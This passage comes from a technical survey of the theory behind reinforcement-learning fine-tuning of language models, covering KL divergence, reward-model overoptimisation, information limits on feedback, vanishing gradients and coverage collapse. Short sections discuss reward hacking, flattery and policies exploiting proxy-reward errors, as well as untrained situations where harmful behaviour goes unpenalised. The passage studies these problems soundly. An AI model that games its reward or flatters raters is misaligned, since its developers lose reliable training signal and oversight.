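The formula is exact when rewards never tie and each single output has a negligible probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and with 0-or-1 rewards it can be far too high. At a pass rate of 0.1, the best of 16 outputs is a success with probability $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$, and the KL divergence is 1.42 nats. With 1,000 outputs the bound is 5.9 nats, but the actual KL divergence can't exceed 2.30. For 0-or-1 rewards, best-of-$n$ also belongs to the previous section's family of policies, because it doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs within the successes or within the failures. The best of 16 at this pass rate is the same policy as $\pi^*$ with $\beta \approx 0.27$.

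*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a different bound that takes into account how likely the chosen output was under the base model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{best of } n}}\left[\log\frac{1-(1-\pi_0(y))^n}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

For an output that the base model almost always produces, the term inside the brackets is close to zero, as it should be. For very rare outputs it is close to $\log n$, which is too high by $(n-1)/n$. The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists a bound of $n - 1 - \log n$ for the divergence of the base model from the best-of-$n$ policy. This is 12.2 nats for $n = 16$, and it is so large because the best-of-$n$ policy almost never produces the base model's worst outputs.

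### KL divergence and forgetting

If two policies do equally well on a new task, the one further from the base model may have lost more of its old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO on a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty, then measured performance on unrelated tasks. The GRPO models kept nearly all their old skills as they improved, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much of theirs, with the largest losses in the maths runs.

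To find out why, the researchers ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A network had to indicate whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different policies could score 100%. The researchers first trained the network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence $D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on the new task, which runs in the opposite direction from the penalty above, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. This held for both training methods.

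When they also used supervised fine-tuning to train the network on the set of correct labels calculated to move it least, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting in this experiment therefore depended on the policy the network ended up with, and the training method mattered because it influenced which policy that was. A policy gradient tends to end near the base model because it reweights outputs that the model already produces, while the texts in supervised fine-tuning can come from any source. An on-policy method without negative scores for wrong answers also stayed close to the base model, which is evidence against the rival explanation that those scores keep it there.

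The near-perfect fit between KL divergence and forgetting comes from a three-layer network, and the evidence from language models is weaker. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.71 and attribute the scatter to noisy estimates. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that GRPO moved models less and harmed other tasks less than supervised fine-tuning did. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and harm to other tasks was only 0.52. The paper estimated the divergence from just 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation. KL divergence still looks like a useful warning sign for forgetting.

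### KL divergence and overoptimisation

KL divergence can also help predict when a model starts to exploit errors in its reward. Developers often train a *reward model* on human judgements and use its scores as the reward. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that pushes its score too high can get worse by human standards. This is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early and influential study, measured it with a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model supplied the labels for training the proxies, so the researchers could check the true score at every stage. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve has the form

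$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak.

Best-of-$n$ sampling reached both the gains and the losses at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, so the same divergence can come with different gains or losses depending on the method. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the curve's typical error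 was half that of a quadratic fit.

### Distance says nothing about direction

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not what it has moved towards. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and 10% end with an exclamation mark. At $\beta = 0.5$, a reward for either property raises its frequency to 45%, a divergence of 0.41 nats. KL divergence is also a poor measure of how important a change is. A shift in style of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, while changing a decision from an even chance of "yes" to a certain "yes" adds only 0.69 nats.

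A standard identity separates the part of the distance that depends on the reward. Let $\pi_R$ be the policy that results from reward rule $R$, let $Y$ be an output of that policy, and let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the trained policies over all the rules the designer might have used. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[D(\pi_R \,\|\, \pi_0)\big] = I(R;Y) + D(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The left side is the average distance moved. On the right, the first term is the information that an output carries about the rule, and the second is the distance from the base model to the average trained policy. In the example with the two answer keys, the policy moved 2 bits. One bit was information about the key, and the other was movement away from Sydney, which both keys caused. In the version where the policy moved 10 bits, 9 were movement that both keys caused. A large KL divergence therefore can't show that a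 policy learned much about its particular reward. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the same identity to a model's weights, with the training data in place of the rule.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

A reward can only guide a policy towards the designer's aim if it contains information about that aim. When people supply the information by choosing between pairs of responses, the number of comparisons limits how far it is worth moving the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the limit for a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given response is relevant to a share $s$ of prompts. After $M$ comparisons, a policy within $K$ nats of the base model can raise the average true reward by at most

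$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2sM)\}}$$

The proof has two parts. First, a policy that stays within $K$ nats can favour good responses only to a limited degree, which caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 16 outputs, with $K = 1.84$, the cap is about $1.92\sigma$, and the average maximum of 16 normal draws is about $1.77\sigma$, so the cap is fairly tight. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contain no information about the rest, so at best the policy chooses the best relevant response among those $2M$. The researchers also constructed datasets and policies that come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound when $K$ and $M$ are large.

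More data therefore raises the data limit very slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a third. The result also suggests letting the KL budget grow in line with $\log(sM)$. The policy doesn't make full use of the data with a smaller budget, and it may start to fit the proxy's errors with a larger one.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because a judgement about one polite reply is usually informative about others. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on real text, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts, 600 responses to each and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%, clearly better than linear or square-root growth in $M$. However, a single gold model doesn't reproduce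 human raters' disagreements with one another or their systematic mistakes.

### The rater as a limited channel

Cao models an earlier step, in which raters communicate what they want. In a context $S$, a person first turns what they really want, $U$, into an internal judgement, $H$, and then expresses that judgement as feedback, $Y$. Each stage can transmit a limited amount of information, and the smaller of the two limits is the channel's capacity, $C$. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback carries at most $C$ bits about what the person wants.

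To turn this into a limit on performance, Cao supposes that there are $N$ equally likely aims. Each has an action that suits it, with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, and any action that points to the wrong aim has a loss of at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$. Fano's inequality, a standard result on how often a guess from limited information must be wrong, then gives

$$\text{average loss} \;\ge\; (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log N}\right)$$

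whenever the right side is positive. Suppose there are 1,024 possible aims, a right action costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. If the feedback carries 3 bits, the average loss is at least $1 - (3+1)/10 = 0.6$. To get the loss down to 0.1, the capacity would have to be at least 8 bits.

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't lower the floor. This is because, in his setup, every decision concerns a freshly drawn aim, and the learner gets one piece of feedback about it. If the aim stays the same over many labels, their information can add up, and four independent labels of 3 bits each could carry more than the 10 bits needed. Developers usually hope to learn stable preferences this way. More labels can also average out careless errors, but the floor returns if raters can't perceive some distinction at all, because every label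 then misses it.

Cao also derives an upper bound on the loss from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's errors on new data by its training errors plus a penalty for how far training moved the distribution over its weights from a fixed prior. For $m$ examples the penalty is about $\sqrt{D/2m}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the prior. The expected value of $D$ is at most $mC$, where $C$ is the capacity in nats, plus several other terms, including the information the context gives about the aim and the information the weights retain about quirks of the data. If $D$ reached $mC$, the penalty would be $\sqrt{C/2}$. For capacities above 2 nats this exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the upper bound would be uninformative. The two bounds apply to the same loss only if the training data also come from the artificial set of aims used for the lower bound.

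Cao suggests that flattery and reward hacking appear when training has used up the real information in the feedback and begins to fit the raters' habits. This is plausible, but the argument is theoretical and doesn't show that actual models have reached that point.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies how much a proxy reward must convey about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The agent knows its environment completely, but the designer must write the proxy $\hat r$ before knowing what the agent will be able to bring about. Both the proxy and the true reward $r^*$ depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them.

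The theorem compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random mostly accomplishes nothing, which leaves the world about as good as it was. An agent that skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit it, and the result is usually worth close to nothing to the designer. Let $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward in the case of skilful maximisation. Let $V^\dagger$ be a safety threshold between that level and the value of acting at random. If the agent's average true reward is to reach $V^\dagger$, then

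$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\max_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $\text{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits. If every outcome has an attainability of at most one in a million, the proxy must contain at least about 4 million bits of information about the true reward.

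A simple case shows why the multiplication occurs. Every outcome has one of a million labels, assigned at random, and only the outcomes with one particular label turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which label that will be, so to reach the threshold of 0.5, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first for at least half the labels. Information about one label doesn't help with any other, and reaching this threshold takes an average of about 4 bits per label.

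The separation between labels depends on the assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound then depends on the attainability of a whole cell instead of a single outcome. If some cells are broad enough that an agent could reach them in one environment out of ten, the bound in the example falls from 4 million bits to 40. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that generalisation is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable together or not at all, grouping them leaves the bound unchanged.

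This is the part of the argument most open to dispute. A designer who wants the power grid to keep running would accept a huge range of outcomes, and agents could reach some of them in most environments. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, but people mostly have preferences about situations they know how to reach. Labels don't have to supply all the bits either. A reward model built on a language model may already contain a great deal of information about human preferences from its pre-training text, and this counts towards the total. The theorem is a valid warning about objectives that fail to generalise, but it doesn't establish how many bits a real objective needs.

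Limiting how hard the agent optimises also changes the result. A third theorem applies the exponential reweighting from the start of this section to the agent's choice of policy, with a starting distribution spread over the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure let the agent do better than those policies, provided only that some of them sometimes turn out better than others. This fits the rise and fall of the gold score, though the theorem doesn't specify how much pressure is safe.

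Another remedy is to keep giving feedback while the agent learns about its environment. In the case with a million labels, a designer who could wait to see which label was attainable would have to solve only one of the million problems. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) defines a measure that fits this situation, the *bit-equivalent*, which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with a given expected reward. With a finite number of actions, it never exceeds the logarithm of that number, so choosing among eight actions takes at most 3 bits. An agent may learn far more than this about its environment without being able to earn more reward.

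### Information about the environment

An optimal policy can carry a lot of information without revealing anything about its reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* finds that an optimal policy carries $n\log m$ bits of information about its environment, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. The information is about the environment's transition probabilities, which are how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem assumes that the observer starts with a uniform belief over all possible transition probabilities and already knows the reward, which can be any non-constant function of the states.

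The proof uses a symmetry between policies. If one policy is best in an environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of another policy's actions wherever the two differ makes the other policy best. Each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to a fraction $1/m^n$ of the original set, which conveys $\log m^n = n\log m$ bits. The theorem covers only deterministic, memoryless policies that are exactly optimal in fully observable environments.

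Because the observer already knows the reward, none of these bits can be about it. The symmetry also implies that, for every non-constant reward, all $m^n$ policies are equally likely to be optimal. So if the reward and the environment are both unknown and independent of each other, seeing the optimal policy gives zero bits of information about the reward. Someone who sees a robot always turn left but doesn't know what lies there can't tell what it is looking for. With a map of the building, they could learn a good deal about its reward from the same behaviour.

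## Theory: when the gradient is large and when it vanishes

### Reward variance

A correct reward can leave a model almost unchanged. It changes the weights only by treating some outputs differently from others, so it has little effect on a prompt where nearly all the model's outputs earn the same reward. *Reward variance* measures how much the reward varies across the outputs that the current policy produces for one prompt. For a 0-or-1 reward, $r^2 = r$, so

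$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The average gradient contains the same factor. Let $g_S$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over successful outputs and $g_F$ its average over failures. Successes make up a share $p$ of outputs and have an advantage of $1-p$, while failures make up a share $1-p$ and have an advantage of $-p$. The gradient of the pass rate is therefore

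$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(g_S - g_F)$$

Decugis and colleagues derive this form for the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the Canberra example, the average change in Canberra's score is $p(1-p) = 3/16 = 0.1875$. The table compares this change with the supervised change at other pass rates, for a task with a single one-word answer.

| Pass rate | Reward variance, and average policy-gradient change in the right answer's score | Supervised change in that score | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
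|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 85% |

The variance, like the binary entropy of the reward, is largest at a pass rate of one half and falls to zero at pass rates of 0 and 1. The small gradient at 0.99 does little harm because the model has almost nothing left to learn. At 0.01, the policy-gradient step is a hundred times smaller than the supervised one, even though the model still has nearly all of the task to learn.

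The last column shows what happens in a real run, which estimates the gradient from samples. At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of 16 outputs has probability $0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$ of containing no success, in which case it gives no update. A group needs 69 outputs to have an even chance of containing at least one success. Larger groups are less likely to contain no successes, but they barely change the average update, because the few groups of 16 that do contain a success produce correspondingly larger updates.

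### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the same problem exists for rewards of any kind. For rewards between $-1$ and $1$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{STD}(r)^{2/3}$$

where $V(x)$ is the average reward on prompt $x$, $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the most that the token scores can move per unit change in the weights. $\text{STD}(r)$ is the square root of the reward variance. The bound doesn't involve the average reward, so a model can be far from the best possible score and still have almost no gradient.

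The proof uses a cutoff $c$ to split the outputs into two sets. By Chebyshev's inequality, the outputs whose reward differs from the average by more than $c$ have a total probability of at most $\text{STD}(r)^2/c^2$, and they contribute at most $4L\gamma\,\text{STD}(r)^2/c^2$ to the gradient. For the other outputs, the softmax makes the derivative with respect to each next token's logit equal to the token's probability times the amount by which choosing it would change the expected reward. That amount is at most $2c$, so these outputs contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Setting $c = \text{STD}(r)^{2/3}$ gives the bound.

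Softmax outputs produce this effect because they keep $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ bounded. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is at most 1, however unlikely the token is. An output that appears once in a million samples therefore contributes at most a millionth of its advantage, times the step size, to the average change in any token's score. If training adjusted the probabilities directly, the derivative would be $1/\pi_\theta$, which would cancel out the output's rarity.

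Boundedness also gives a simpler and tighter bound on the gradient, $2L\gamma\,\text{STD}(r)$, through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the advantage and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. With 0-or-1 rewards, the gradient shrinks even faster, in proportion to $p$. The power of 2/3 is therefore a guaranteed minimum rate of shrinkage, not an estimate of the rate in practice.

The theorem applies to each prompt separately. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt whose gradient is tiny compared with the others' still contributes little. Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when a softmax policy puts almost all its probability on one output. Language models rarely do this, but a model can spread its probability over a thousand outputs and still have no useful gradient if they are all equally bad.

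Razin and colleagues looked for prompts with little reward variance in seven text-generation datasets, using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance and a low average reward. The model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its likely outputs scored about equally badly. On one of these three datasets, which consists of questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and how much training changed its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

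This correlation might exist only because the models rarely sampled a good output. To rule that out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact average gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels per example, then rewarded a single label. When that label was not among the earlier ones, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward.

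They also proved that, for linear models, reinforcement learning needs time that grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}(r)^2$ to make the right label the most likely one, while supervised fine-tuning needs time that grows no faster than $\ln(1/\text{STD}(r))$. Lowering the initial pass rate from 1% to 0.01% therefore multiplies the first bound by about 100 but adds only a constant to the second.

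### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Reward models give graded scores, and developers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of response pairs ranked in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, but the gradient depends on them. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Its accuracy is 100%, but the average gradient is about 35 times smaller than with the true rewards.

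Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, used this to derive a lower bound on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\text{Var}(r)$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. A small initial gradient is not enough to prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly during training, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small.

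A much less accurate reward model can train a policy faster. Suppose it gives one good response a high score and all the others nearly the same low score, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it correctly ranks only the pairs that include the good response, which are 0.2% of all pairs. Training still raises the probability of that response quickly if the initial policy produces it reasonably often. If the policy almost never produces it, the rewards have very low variance and training is slow. A reward model that gives a different good response the high score could then work better, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

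The theorems about faster and slower teachers assume exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for every complete output, which no language model has. The experiments used ordinary language models. In the main one, a strong reward model stood in for human judgement as the true reward, and the researchers trained five weaker reward models on its labels. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but put the responses' scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

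The five weaker models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly, but their reward variance was 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the compressed reward. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one weaker model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. These correlations come from only a few reward functions, and the researchers designed one of them to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

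Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the weaker models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could begin to fall, which is the overoptimisation described earlier. In a second experiment, with public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to 3 billion, the best reward model depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest gain in the true reward.

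Multiplying the scores by a constant would fix the example with three responses, and GRPO does this automatically for each prompt when it divides by the standard deviation. But the division also magnifies any errors in the scores, and when the gaps are small the errors may be larger than the gaps. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO. If a developer instead samples many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores. A reward with low variance can therefore still distinguish good outputs from bad ones, but a policy gradient learns from it slowly.

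### The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio

A gradient can also be hard to use because its estimate is noisy. For one weight $k$, the *signal-to-noise ratio* of an estimated gradient $\hat g$ is

$$\text{SNR}_k = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_k]|}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\hat g_k)}}$$

Averaging over $n$ independent episodes divides the noise by $\sqrt n$ and leaves the signal unchanged, so doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many episodes. Decugis and colleagues estimate that, for a prompt with pass rate $p$ and $G$ outputs, the variance of $g_S - g_F$ is proportional to $1/(G\,p(1-p))$, because this difference depends on averages over successes and failures, and one of these groups is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If the underlying signal is equally strong at every difficulty, the signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to $\sqrt{G\,p(1-p)}$. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 would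 need about 25 times as many outputs as one with a pass rate of 0.5 to give an equally reliable direction, and its average gradient would still be 25 times smaller.

### Routine turns in long tasks

Long agent tasks add another source of noise. A coding agent makes a few choices that matter, such as which file to change, and many that don't, such as whether to rerun a failing test or read its saved log. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a turn *routine* if no action the policy might take there changes the distribution of the final reward. All other turns are *critical*, and the *decision density* $\rho$ is the expected share of critical turns.

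GRPO weights every turn in an episode by the same advantage. Routine turns contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because their actions are unrelated to the reward. But in a single episode, the update still makes those actions more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. These random changes cancel out only over many episodes. Pernot and Retault call this *signal dilution*.

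An alternative is to train a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward from each point in the episode, and use its predictions to give each turn its own advantage. A perfect critic gives every routine turn an advantage of zero. If routine turns are added while the number of critical turns stays fixed, the noise variance of the GRPO-style gradient grows in proportion to the length of the episode, but with a perfect critic it stays constant. The critic therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor that grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$ as $\rho$ falls. With an imperfect critic whose errors add noise $\sigma^2$ per turn, the factor grows as $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}$ and levels off once $\rho$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$. A long task in which every turn matters has no signal dilution, so length alone doesn't cause it.

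Pernot and Retault tested the formula in a maze they built, where an agent has to choose the right door at several points. Before the next door, the agent makes a number of routine turns that the researchers set, and the routine paths all lead to equivalent places. The table shows the two ends of the range they tested, with a small transformer as the policy.

| | Every turn critical | One turn in 51 critical |
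|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio before training, perfect critic relative to GRPO-style | 2.3 | 17.4 |
| Training steps to reach an average reward of 0.9, GRPO-style relative to critic | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The fitted exponent for the signal-to-noise ratio was $-0.508$, very close to the predicted $-0.5$. The effect on training was much smaller, with the number of training steps only doubling while the relative signal-to-noise ratio rose more than sevenfold. The critic in the training runs also used extra episodes from each state it visited, which a count of training steps leaves out. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments with language-model agents, and nobody knows the decision density of real tasks. They describe $\rho^{-1/2}$ as an upper limit on what a critic could gain, because real turns are seldom perfectly routine and real critics make errors.

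### Reweighting and selecting prompts

Developers can counter small gradients by giving hard prompts more weight. Decugis and colleagues show that many variants of GRPO differ mainly in the factor that multiplies $g_S - g_F$. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives $p(1-p)$. Dividing the result by the standard deviation gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by the mean reward instead, as MaxRL does, gives $1-p$, which would restore the supervised step's factor from the first table.

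These formulas apply when the pass rate is known. With groups of 16, the average factors are much lower for hard prompts, because most groups contain no successes.

| Method | Average factor at $p = 0.01$ | At $p = 0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | 0.009 | 0.23 | 25 |
| Then divide by the standard deviation | 0.037 | 0.48 | 13 |
| Divide by the mean instead | 0.14 | 0.50 | 3.6 |

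With unlimited outputs, the factor in the bottom row would be 0.99 at a pass rate of 0.01. It is 0.14 instead because 85% of groups give no update under any of these methods. Reweighting uses the same rewards, so it adds no information, and it can increase the noise by relying heavily on a few successes. It may be more useful indirectly, because if it raises the pass rate on a hard prompt, later rewards on that prompt will carry more information.

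Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much there is to learn from hard prompts. Decugis and colleagues find that if every prompt offers an equally strong signal, the best factor is $p(1-p)$, which subtracting the mean already gives. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming problems with factors proportional to $p(1-p)^\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ favours harder prompts. For the smaller model, $\alpha = 2$ raised the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds by 5% over GRPO. For the larger one, $\alpha = 1$ worked best. They then tried a schedule that began with hard prompts and shifted toward medium ones, while also adjusting the weight on failures. It reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed choice on the smaller model and 2,000 steps sooner on the larger.

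Another approach is to choose prompts with pass rates near one half. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) saved prompts that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and reused those closest to 50%, generating new outputs each time. Reused prompts made up as much as three quarters of each batch. In runs on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, this reduced the number of prompts with no successes and raised accuracy faster at first, but the gains levelled off and ordinary training caught up. Baroian and Berger attribute the plateau to settings that reused prompts too aggressively.

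Selecting prompts that the model can already solve half the time increases the information per output, because each pass-or-fail reward can then carry a full bit. But the model learns nothing directly from the prompts left out, and solves them later only if skills learned from the selected prompts transfer.

When a model almost never succeeds on a prompt, developers can add information that its own samples don't provide. On the dataset of questions about stories, Razin and colleagues tried raising the learning rate, making the outputs more random and rewarding entropy. None of these raised the training reward above the default of 0.10, but a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. On some datasets, a supervised phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised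 phase. The models learned from the target texts what kind of output the task required, which they had almost no chance of discovering by sampling. The experiments used small, older models, and larger models may need this help on fewer tasks.

### Behaviours the base model rarely produces

*Coverage* describes how easily a model can find the best outputs by sampling. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it as

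$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of outputs with the highest reward on prompt $x$. This is the average number of samples needed to see one of them, so a smaller number means better coverage. If a developer draws $N$ outputs per prompt and keeps the best, the chance of missing every optimal output is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi/N$.

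A policy gradient has no such guarantee, because it samples from a policy that changes during training. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 10% of the time, a good answer (reward 0.9) 80% of the time, and a bad answer (reward 0) 10% of the time. One average policy-gradient step of size 1 on the three logits raises the average reward from 0.82 to 0.83, but lowers the probability of the best answer from 10% to 9.7%. The good answer's logit rises more than the best answer's because the model already gives the good answer much more often.

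Huang and colleagues prove that this can become extreme, a phenomenon they call *coverage collapse*. They construct a problem with a single prompt, where the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training with exact gradients raises the average reward at every step, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value. The number of steps needed to bring the average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum then grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

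A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the probability of the best response from falling close to zero. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after that fall. Resetting the reference model to the latest policy at intervals, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, allows a much stronger penalty, because each stage needs only a small improvement. For softmax policies on top of fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that such resets keep the total number of samples and steps within limits set by the base model's coverage.

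The construction relies on graded rewards. With a 0-or-1 reward and a single prompt, the average reward is the probability of an optimal output, so an exact gradient step that raises the average reward also raises that probability. Collapse is still possible on some prompts when many share the same weights, because an update that helps on common prompts may hurt on rare ones.

Even the guarantee for resets helps little with behaviours the base model almost never produces, because the required number of samples grows with $\mathcal{C}_\pi$. Further pre-training may make such behaviours learnable, but it also leaves less for rewards to improve. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the largest gains from checkpoints that can already learn from the reward but still have room to improve.

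If a behaviour never appears in any sampled output, its reward can't affect training. Two runs with the same random draws, whose rewards differ only on that behaviour, end with identical weights. If the behaviour occurs in one output in a million, a run of 1,000 steps with 512 outputs per step has about a 60% chance of never sampling it, unless training on other outputs makes it more common. Likewise, if a model would do something harmful only in situations that training never includes, a penalty for it has no direct effect. The developer then has to rely on what the model learned from other penalties generalising to those situations.

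## Theory: why the same reward acts differently under different parameterisations

### One reward, three speeds

A gradient is a slope with respect to the numbers that training adjusts, so how fast a reward changes behaviour depends on the parameterisation. An example with two actions shows how large this effect is. The first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The policy chooses the first with probability $p$, so the average reward is also $p$. Assume exact gradients and steps small enough for $p$ to change smoothly. The learning rate $\eta$ multiplies each step.

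If training adjusts $p$ directly, the slope of the average reward is always 1, so $p$ rises at the constant speed $\eta$.

A language model instead adjusts softmax scores, also called logits. If the second action's score stays at zero and the first's is $z$, softmax gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor enters twice. The slope of the average reward with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so $z$ rises at speed $\eta\,p(1-p)$, and $p$ rises at $p(1-p)$ times the speed of $z$:

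$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

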